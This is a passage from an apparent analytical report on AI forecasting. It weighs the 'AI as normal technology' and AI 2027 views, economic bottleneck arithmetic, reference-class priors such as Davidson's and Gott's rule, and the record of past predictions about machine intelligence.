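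If a machine does nearly all the work, people can match it only by using it. Strong chess programs have reached that stage, and a human partner now adds little to them. The definition of superintelligence used here avoids this problem because it compares machines with human experts who have only the tools of 2010. A machine could meet that definition even if experts with AI tools kept up with it, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about power even if their opponents were right about superintelligence.

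Their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests already looks doubtful. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems beat professional canvassers at getting people to donate to charity. The result doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests.

### How much the boldest users matter

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, and that the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it adopts a sepsis predictor, whereas a doctor can type a question into a chatbot. In July 2025, X's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The project also cites surveys in which 76 percent of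 doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

Such figures measure how many people have tried AI, and trying it may change very little. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added slower, more capable "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That rise also supports the case for rapid change, because changing one product was enough to remove the barrier of having to choose a model.

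The better argument in the reply is that the AI 2027 scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know their own products and have strong reasons to use them. Slow adoption in hospitals and courts is therefore good evidence that the wider economy will change slowly, but weak evidence against fast progress inside AI companies.

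Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the most important limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They concede that if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

### What both camps accept

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. Both groups agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all, and the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

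Both groups thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up, up from under 1 percent for the best model six months earlier. But neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, because a system can do well on average and still occasionally fail absurdly.

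Both groups also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's 2026 counterexample to Erdős's conjecture already makes that prediction look too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can produce strong AGI by training ever larger models. They think it would take a long period of feedback from the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will produce strong AGI much sooner. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* adds that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being like earlier technologies, so a slow start wouldn't show that AI is like them.

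### Why the last tasks matter most

Simple arithmetic shows why AI could seem normal for so long. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, output per worker rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

Automating the last tenth of the work raises the limit on output far more than automating the first nine tenths, because whatever isn't automated still takes as long as it did. If half the work becomes instant, output can at most double. If 90 percent becomes instant, output can rise tenfold, but if that 90 percent only becomes ten times faster, output rises about 5.3-fold. With 99 percent instant, the limit is a hundredfold, and with 100 percent this limit disappears.

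This calculation is generous because it assumes that people whose tasks disappear can move to the tasks that remain. Programmers can't become nurses in a month, and if the number of nurses stays fixed, cheaper software helps a hospital much less.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, which are useless without each other, and very high for two brands of petrol. When σ is below 1, any input that stays scarce eventually limits total output, however plentiful the others become.

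The economist Charles Jones calls such scarce inputs "weak links". *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) notes that a 2026 paper by Jones contrasts explosive futures with futures limited by bottlenecks. For example, suppose σ is 0.5, one kind of work receives a share *s* of all spending, and AI makes that work unlimited while everything else stays fixed. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If software receives 2 percent of spending, unlimited software makes the economy only about 2 percent larger. If AI instead makes all office work unlimited, and office work receives a third of spending, the economy grows by 50 percent.

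In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used a similar approach to estimate how much AI would add to productivity within ten years. He judged that AI could affect about 20 percent of work tasks, that automating about 23 percent of those would be profitable within the decade, and that doing so would cut their costs by about 14.4 percent on average. Multiplying these figures gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the ten years.

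Those inputs now look low because they came from early studies of much weaker systems, and the cost of running AI has fallen steeply since. Doubling all three would raise the gain to about 5.3 percent, or roughly half a percentage point a year, which would be valuable but far from a transformation. The method also leaves out most of what faster science might add.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the very large differences between economic forecasts mainly to whether forecasters assume that AGI will arrive. AI researchers tend to assume it will, while most economists don't. Low estimates consider models like GPT-4 and assume slow adoption, so they can be right about those models without being a good guide to the effects of later ones.

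### Can more thinking replace more computing?

A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress inside an AI company. A million artificial researchers might produce more ideas than the company's chips could test. But they might also plan their experiments so well that they needed fewer of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to find out which is closer to the truth. They combine research computing *K* and research labour *L* into a total research effort:

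F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power. The table shows what the formula implies if γ is one half, computing power stays fixed and AI multiplies the labour.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
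| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |

If σ is above 1, the feedback loop can cause an explosion on fixed hardware as long as φ + λ exceeds 1, as described earlier. If σ is below 1, fixed hardware limits research effort, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. If φ did exceed 1, even a fixed number of human researchers would make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

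One estimate of σ, which measures how easily labour and computing power replace each other, uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is based on how much more computing power the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to that price, computing power per employee rises about sixfold. On this reading, the two replace each other easily, and a runaway loop is possible.

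They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of the largest models, because useful experiments may have to grow along with those models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for shoes. On this reading, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

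Computing power's growing share of spending has two possible explanations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so companies may have been buying more of the cheaper input. But as models got bigger, each large experiment became more expensive relative to wages, so companies may instead have been paying more for something they couldn't do without.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they used one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing at every company. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer. A company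 could learn more by giving some research teams extra AI labour, but no extra computing power, and comparing their results with other teams'.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, list further possible bottlenecks, such as data and human judgement about which ideas are promising. They also note that better algorithms have historically depended on growing computing power. A shortage of electricity, or of money for new chips, could therefore slow software research too.

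### Things that take time to build and test

TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took about ten years to build. In 2024 xAI said it had set up its Colossus data centre in only 122 days, but it used an existing factory building and chips that another company had already made.

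Medicine has longer delays. Suppose a drug takes twelve years from the first idea to approval, and trials in people take seven of them. If AI made everything before the trials instant, the drug would still take seven years. Directly testing whether a treatment lets healthy 40-year-olds live past 100 would take even longer, about sixty years, though researchers could get an answer sooner if they found an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

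The COVID-19 vaccines showed that such delays are hard to avoid but that people can shorten them considerably. Moderna settled on a design within days of the release of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Nearly all the time between went on testing and production. Vaccines usually take many times longer than these eleven months, but governments paid for factories in advance and companies ran steps in parallel.

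A delay also differs from a slow rate. If AI designed a thousand good drugs in one year and there were enough patients and clinics to test them, all thousand could finish their trials seven years later. The delay would postpone the medical revolution without making it smaller. But delays add up when each step has to wait for the one before. If each generation of chips needed a new factory that took three years to build, ten generations would take thirty years, however quickly AI designed the chips.

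### What adoption looks like so far

The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). At that pace, it would take about eleven more years to reach 90 percent. It could take less time, because adoption usually speeds up partway through, but the share includes firms that use AI only a little.

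Large companies are further along in adopting AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating earnings stayed at 37 percent.

Speeding up one task can raise final output by much less, as software development shows. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise correspondingly, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). By the bottleneck formula, if writing code were 36 percent of the work of releasing a program, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by the same 30 percent. Downloads may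 have lagged because users have no more time to try new programs than before.

AI companies may have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, yet the company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

The wider economy also still looks ordinary. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market. His reasons are that economic growth is average, unemployment is below 5 percent, and employment and wages are rising in jobs that seemed vulnerable. Young people may be an exception. In a 2026 update to their work on AI and jobs, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed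 to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

These figures fit the normal-technology view well, and a slow start to a larger change almost as well. Ruan describes research on the "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend heavily on reorganisation and training that the statistics don't record, and measured gains come later. Factory electrification followed roughly that course. But people can use a J-curve to explain away any disappointing figure, so the explanation becomes less convincing with each year that the gains fail to appear.

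### Delay or prevention

Obstacles to automation would keep the future close to the present only if they were permanent and affected a large part of the economy. If a tenth of all work could never be automated, output per worker could still rise about tenfold, more than output per head grew during the whole twentieth century. With half of all work permanently off limits, output per worker could only double, and most people would still recognise their world.

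Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict that kind of permanent resistance. In the Asterisk statement, they expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones, while people still decide how to use AI and keep control of it. That would be a transformation even if it took a century. Their argument is strong evidence against rapid change, but it gives little reason to expect the future to resemble the present.

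Machines might also remove some of the bottlenecks. Tasks that still need people would become relatively more expensive, and Genewein and colleagues expect this to increase the pressure to automate them. Growth would pay for more chips and data. AI systems might learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size gave a reliable answer, the same computing power would allow a thousand times as many tests. This would ease the bottleneck only if AI became better than human researchers at learning from small tests.

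The speed at which machines learn may not be fixed either. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because every round of testing had to be safe, but the AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager has had about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. But it still shows that learning to drive doesn't inherently require billions of kilometres of data.

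Bottlenecks that come from rules and rivalry are harder to remove. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many pages, the judge has more to read and may not decide the case any sooner. The AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. It might, but air traffic control stayed out of date despite clever proposals for updating it. People may also choose to keep a rule because it slows things down.

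Slow adoption offers much less protection against deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. A hospital might need ten years to rebuild its work around AI, while a criminal could use the same model to attack the hospital's computers the day it was released.

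## Setting a starting probability for an unprecedented event

A forecaster can estimate the chance of rain on a day in June by counting how many past June days were wet, but superintelligence has never arrived, so there are no past cases to count. The usual solution is to describe the event more generally, until similar events have happened before. Before 1969 nobody had landed on the Moon, but people had flown rockets, finished large engineering projects and missed many deadlines, and each gave some idea of what to expect.

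Statisticians call such a set of comparable cases a *reference class*. It suggests a *prior*, the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence about it. That evidence, such as what this year's AI systems can do, may then change the probability a lot.

### Which past cases count

Superintelligence belongs to several reference classes at once, and they give very different answers.

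Sceptics often compare the prediction that superintelligent machines will transform the world with earlier predictions of upheaval, such as the Second Coming or the end of scarcity. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession can turn such a record into a probability. After *k* trials with *s* successes, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (*s* + 1)/(*k* + 2). If 50 earlier predictions of upheaval had all failed, the next would have a 1 in 52 chance of coming true, or about 2 percent.

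Technologists prefer to compare human-level AI with other ambitious technologies. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, lists 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years to complete. The field of AI dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and turned 70 in 2026, so human-level AI is not yet overdue by that standard.

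Economic historians might compare a transformation by superintelligent machines with earlier changes of growth regime. There have been two in the last 10,000 years, farming and industry. That is a rate of 0.02 percent a year, which gives a probability of about 1.5 percent for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. But technology now changes far more in a year than it did in the Bronze Age. Davidson assumes two transformative developments in history and makes the chance of another in any year proportional to that year's technological progress. His upper limit is about 1 in 130 a year, nearly 40 times the first rate, though it is based on much the same history.

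Each reference class has a flaw. A collection of failed predictions was selected for failure, and a correct prediction of the end of the world would leave nobody to record it. A fair collection would include everything people predicted at some date, before anyone knew the outcomes. Davidson's list contains only successes, so he lowers his cautious estimate. The growth class is small, with only two members.

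There is no neutral way to choose a reference class, but some choices are easier to defend. The cases in a good class share the features that would cause the event. Most prophets of upheaval had no working prototypes, whereas AI researchers have systems that improve every year, so the record of prophecy is limited evidence about AI. Davidson uses several classes and gives each a weight. He trusts the record of serious scientific fields most and the record of mathematical conjectures least. The data on conjectures are the best he has, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building a mind.

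### A prior from elapsed time

Davidson then asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had succeeded yet. In the simplest version, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

Imagine that before the real trials began there had been one success and *b* failures. These imaginary trials stand for whatever people knew about the difficulty at the outset, so the first real year has a chance of 1/(*b* + 1). Every real failure adds one to the denominator. After *n* failures, the chance that the next year fails too is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). Multiplying this by the corresponding fractions for the following years cancels nearly everything, and the chance of at least one success within *m* more years is

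*m* / (*b* + *n* + *m*).

With *b* = 1, this is Laplace's rule. Here *n* is the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, and *m* is the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. Laplace's rule gives human-level AI a chance of 74/145, or 51 percent, by 2100. With *b* = 299, Davidson's central choice, the chance is 74/443, or 17 percent.

The table applies the formula to starting values that Davidson considers.

| Basis for the starting value | Chance in the first year | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance by 2100 |
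|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 2 | 1 in 72 | 51% |
| Scientific fields, optimistic reading | 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 38% |
| Transformative developments, upper limit | 1 in 130 | 1 in 200 | 27% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 1 in 240 | 24% |
| Davidson's central choice | 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 17% |
| Low end of his preferred range | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 6% |

Laplace's rule is very optimistic, though it looks neutral. It implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of building human-level AI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Its estimates also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Two-year trials lower the ten-year figure to 83 percent, and one-month trials raise it to 99 percent. Davidson avoids this by first judging how likely success was within a period such as 50 or 100 years, and then choosing *b* to match.

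The seventy years of failure can also help to decide between the rows. Suppose that in 1956 someone was equally confident in *b* = 1 and *b* = 299. The chance of 70 straight failures is *b*/(*b* + 70), which is 1.4 percent for *b* = 1 and 81 percent for *b* = 299. After seeing the failures, this person should give *b* = 1 a weight of less than 2 percent, which brings the combined estimate for 2100 back to 17 percent. The same test hardly separates *b* = 299 from *b* = 999, because the failures are unsurprising under either value.

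The long wait for human-level AI is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. With *b* = 299, seventy years without success lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who puts the chance at one in several thousand today has to assume it was already about that low in 1956, and needs a reason other than the failures since then.

Some people would start the clock in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable by Davidson's reckoning. That raises the estimate for 2100 only from 17 to 19 percent if *b* stays at 299, but from 51 to 73 percent if *b* = 1.

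### What Davidson adds and what he leaves out

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because a field that doubles its total research every five years does as much work in the next five years as in its whole history so far. So Davidson also counts trials by the amount of research done and by the computing power used to develop the largest systems. His central estimate for 2036 is 4 percent when he counts years, 8 percent when he counts research and about 15 percent when he counts computing power. He combines the three estimates, assigns an initial 10 percent probability that human-level AI can never be built, and gets 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2100 are 5 and 35 percent.

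His target is a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. That is stricter than this report's definition of human-level AI, so his figures should be somewhat low for our definition. He admits, though, his method is too coarse to reflect small changes in the definition.

The method deliberately ignores what machines can do. The isolated person Davidson imagines has never heard of a language model. Davidson also leaves out estimates of how much computation a mind needs, comparisons between AI systems and brains, theorems about computation, and the opinions of AI researchers. Some readers will think he has excluded all the evidence that matters. He accepts that the more someone trusts such evidence, the less they should rely on his result.

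Ignoring the state of the art can make the estimate too high as well as too low. In 2021 it was already fairly clear that human-level AI would not arrive within a couple of years. When Davidson added the assumption that it would not arrive by 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell from 8 to 4.6 percent. He had to add this assumption himself because the method spreads probability smoothly over the years, so it cannot represent a belief that success is unlikely before 2050 but likely soon after.

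Davidson set the weights by intuition and had not yet tested the method on past cases. He suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter and checking how well the formula would have done. Until someone does this, 17 or 20 percent is only a reasonable starting point.

### Gott's rule

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, proposes a prior that needs even less information. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth has a special place in space, and Gott extends this to time. If you come across something at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 95 percent chance that you are in the middle 95 percent of that lifetime. Its future is 39 times as long as its past at the start of that middle stretch, and one thirty-ninth as long at the end.

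Industrial society is about 250 years old. By Gott's rule it has a 95 percent chance of lasting between about 6 and 9,750 more years (250/39 and 250 × 39), and an even chance of lasting at least another 250. The chance that something of age *n* ends within *m* more years is *m*/(*n* + *m*), which is the earlier formula with *b* set to zero. By this formula, industrial society has a 23 percent chance of ending by 2100.

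Gott had the idea in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave the Wall an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. He also derived a total lifespan of 200,000 to 8 million years for the human species.

The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, shows why Gott's rule can't be applied to everything. At a stranger's fiftieth birthday party, the rule gives her a one-in-three chance of living past 150, which is wrong because we know how long people live. According to Caves, learning something's age only rules out lifespans shorter than that age, and the remaining lifespans keep their relative probabilities. Gott's argument from random timing would be sound for a visitor who did not know when the Wall went up, but without knowing its age, that visitor could not turn the argument into a number of years.

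Gott's predictions follow only from a particular prior, in which the probability of a total lifespan *T* is proportional to 1/*T*². That prior is reasonable for someone who knows of no natural timescale for the thing in question, but such cases are rare. Caves considers the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it an even chance of surviving another 123 years. If journals instead face a constant risk of closing and last 60 years on average, the chance is about 13 percent.

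Gott later reported that the rule's 95 percent range had been correct for 94.55 percent of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, with one case still open. This suggests that the rule can be well calibrated across a mixed group. But for a leader who had been in office for four years, the range ran from five weeks to 156 years, and Caves objects that anyone can succeed with ranges this wide.

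Choosing what to measure is an even bigger problem for the long-run future. The present condition could count as industrial society (250 years old), as farming society (10,000 years) or as a world with electronic computers but no human-level AI (about 81 years, if computers date from 1945). The rule gives these a 23 percent, 0.7 percent and 48 percent chance, respectively, of ending by 2100. These are probabilities of slightly different events, and the rule gives no way to choose among them. Each figure also combines the chance of transformation with the chance of collapse.

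### The suspicion of living at a special time

Gott's principle is also an argument against believing that a turning point in history is near. Many people have believed this about their own time. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries.

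*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) describes two reasons for believing the hinge claim. On the "time of perils" view, people have learned how to destroy themselves but not yet how to prevent it. On the "value lock-in" view, a coming technology, most likely superintelligence, will let whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history. An earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), reports MacAskill's impression that many people who share his concern for the far future gave the hinge claim a probability above 30 percent.

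MacAskill thinks that is far too high. He measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly, rather than investing it for later. If people settle 0.1 percent of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could be yet to come. Someone who reasons as if they were a random member of that population should start with a one in a million trillion (10^−18) chance of being among the million most influential. He accepts that there are strong reasons to think this century is unusually influential, but doubts that they can overcome such a low prior.

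Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds a flaw in this calculation. It assumes an enormous future, but people who believe in the hinge usually do so because they fear there may not be one. If the number of people to come is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/*N*, where *N* is that number in millions, not 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This is small, but more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

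MacAskill also argues from a trend of growing influence over the future. An educated European in 1600 knew too little science, and held too many mistaken moral beliefs, to do much deliberate good for the distant future. People today can do more, so people in future will probably be able to do even more. Mogensen replies that MacAskill compares the present with the past but says little to show that influence had been rising before. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. Persuading people to care about strangers counts as investment, for example, while changing a society's values in other ways seems to count as spending. People in 1600 helped to shape everyone who came after, so the claim that they had less influence depends heavily on where that line is drawn.

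The debate matters less than it first appears to for the question of whether superintelligent machines will transform the future. Only one period can be the most influential ever, but a transformation can happen in a century that ranks fifth or fiftieth. Farming and industry, for example, both transformed the world. A tiny prior that a century is the most influential is therefore no reason to assign a tiny prior to a transformation.

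People also know more about their position than a random member of history would. At least 100 billion people have been born so far. If a trillion trillion are still to come, a random member of humanity would have only about a one-in-ten-trillion chance of being born as early as people alive today. Anyone who uses MacAskill's population figure has therefore already accepted that the present is highly unusual in one respect. People born this early may well have unusual influence over what follows.

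### Are all views of the future extraordinary?

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky says he thinks there is a good chance that AI will cause an explosion of productivity by 2100, after which civilisation could begin to spread through the galaxy. People alive today would then be living at the very start of the short period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up. He admits that for years the strangeness of this idea was probably his main reason for doubting it.

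On what Karnofsky calls the conservative view, civilisation still spreads through the galaxy but takes 500 years, or even 100,000. On a chart of 15 billion years that is a thousand pixels wide, each pixel covers 15 million years, so the delay doesn't show. People alive now would still be among the first of an immense number. On the sceptical view, civilisation never spreads through the galaxy, because it is impossible, nobody wants to do it, humanity dies out first or aliens prevent it. Karnofsky finds it strange to be sure of this so soon after people built the first spacecraft and computers. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he adds that if growth slows down for good, people today are living near the end of the fastest growth there will ever be.

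The argument works against the conservative view, but it proves little about when the breakthrough will come. It shows that people who expect humanity to settle the galaxy eventually can't reject an early date merely because it would make the present special. But if the breakthrough could come at any time in the next 100,000 years and nothing favoured one century over another, the chance of it coming this century would be one in a thousand. Karnofsky grants that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive now.

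The argument is weaker against the sceptic. Karnofsky gives the sceptical possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 percent. He calls it wild to be nearly certain that settlement will never happen, but a sceptic can be only fairly confident. Living near a peak of growth is also less surprising than it sounds, because population peaks at about the same time. If at least 100 billion people have been born and 8.2 billion are alive now, up to about 8 percent of everyone ever born is alive today, so the present makes up a much larger share of human history when measured in people than in years.

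Karnofsky also asks why nobody else seems to have filled the galaxy. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, in which case humanity has already passed the hardest steps. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would count strongly against his view, since whatever stopped other species from spreading would probably stop humans too.

So the strangeness of a claim about the present is a reason to demand good evidence for it, but not a substitute for that evidence. Everyone who thinks about very long periods has to accept something odd about the present, but the oddities differ in size, and we can't use any of them to work out when a transformation would happen.

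### Multiplying the steps

The argument for a transformed future has several links, and one way to combine them is to estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The numbers in this table are invented. The last column shows how the final answer changes when one link moves across its range while the others stay at their central values.

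| Link | Central value | Range | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Superintelligence is possible | 95% | 80–99% | 27–33% |
| B. Human-level AI exists by 2100, given A | 60% | 20–90% | 11–48% |
| C. Superintelligence exists by 2100, given A and B | 70% | 40–90% | 18–41% |
| D. It transforms human life by 2100, given A, B and C | 80% | 50–95% | 20–38% |

Multiplying the central values gives 32 percent. Using the lowest value for every link gives 3 percent, and using the highest gives 76 percent. Arguments about whether superintelligence is possible can move this person's answer by only a few points, while the date of human-level AI can move it by 37 points, so more evidence about that date would help most.

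The 32 percent is the probability of only one route to a transformed future. Cheap human-level AI might transform the future without superintelligence, and so might some other technology. If the chance of a transformation by other means is 20 percent when the chain fails, the total probability of a transformed future by 2100 is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.20, or about 46 percent. People who only multiply the chain often report the probability of their own scenario as if it were the probability of any transformation.

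Detail makes this mistake harder to notice. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break were together. The second group gave the higher probability. That can't be right, because every invasion followed by a break is also a break. A story about superintelligence likewise becomes more vivid but less probable when it specifies which company builds the machine, in what year, how the company loses control and which industry the machine seizes. If five such details each have a 70 percent chance, given the ones before, the whole story has a 17 percent chance. A critic makes the reverse mistake by rejecting the general claim after refuting one detailed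 story, which accounts for only a small part of the general claim's probability.

Dividing a chain into too many steps can also make almost any achievement look hopeless. Ten steps at 80 percent each give 11 percent, and twenty give about 1 percent. If a step with an 80 percent chance is split into two equally likely halves, the first should get about 89 percent, and so should the second, given that the first succeeds. People tend to write down 80 percent for each half instead, which lowers the estimate to 64 percent without any new evidence. They also tend to judge late steps by today's conditions. In a world that already has human-level AI, companies would have better research tools and much more money than they do now, which would make the next step easier.

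As a check, Davidson models human-level AI as several separate achievements that researchers must all complete, and adjusts their difficulty so that the chance of finishing everything within the first 100 years stays at about 25 percent. The chance by 2036 then rises from 4.2 percent with one achievement to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. It rises because a project with many parts is very unlikely to finish in its first decades, so more of the same total probability falls later. This result depends on not knowing how many parts remain. Someone who knew that several hard and unrelated parts were still missing in 2020 should have lowered the estimate, but Davidson leaves that judgement out because it depends on the state of AI research.

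### Adding the evidence

Bayes's rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Davidson's central starting value for the probability of human-level AI by 2100 was 17 percent, or odds of about 1 to 5. AI systems in 2026 solve research-level problems in mathematics. Suppose, for illustration, that this had a 40 percent chance of happening by now if human-level AI is coming by 2100, and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. The evidence is four times as likely in the first case, so the odds become 4 to 5, or 44 percent.

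If the evidence were twice as likely, the result would be 29 percent, and if it were ten times as likely, 67 percent. The prior also matters, because with Laplace's 51 percent as the prior, the same factor of four would give 81 percent.

Choosing the factor is the difficult part, because it requires imagining how AI would look today if it were going to stall. A sceptic might put the factor close to one, arguing that machines could master mathematics long before they could run a company because mathematics is unusually easy to check. It would be a mistake to count the seventy years of failure again, since the formula already uses them, or to multiply the odds by four for every new test score. If three tests measure much the same ability in the same models, multiplying the odds by four three times would raise the probability from 17 percent to 93 percent, even though the three results together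 may be worth little more than one as evidence.

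## What forecasters expect and how such forecasts have fared

Most people who want a date for human-level AI ask experts rather than work through priors and evidence themselves. Experts have predicted dates for machine intelligence since the field began, and their predictions have been wrong by being both too early and too late.

### Dates that passed

In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and he assumed that human thought followed the same law. He calculated that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of how people forecast technology.

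In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was badly wrong, even though he knew the field well and had helped write one of the first programs that proved theorems in logic. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear by 2000, and Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023. Vinge had added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date has not yet passed.

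Some company leaders and researchers have made the same mistake over shorter periods. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei had expected it to write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are not a fair sample. Amodei's prediction also looks like it is coming true late, at least at his own company, where AI wrote over 80 percent of the approved code by May 2026.

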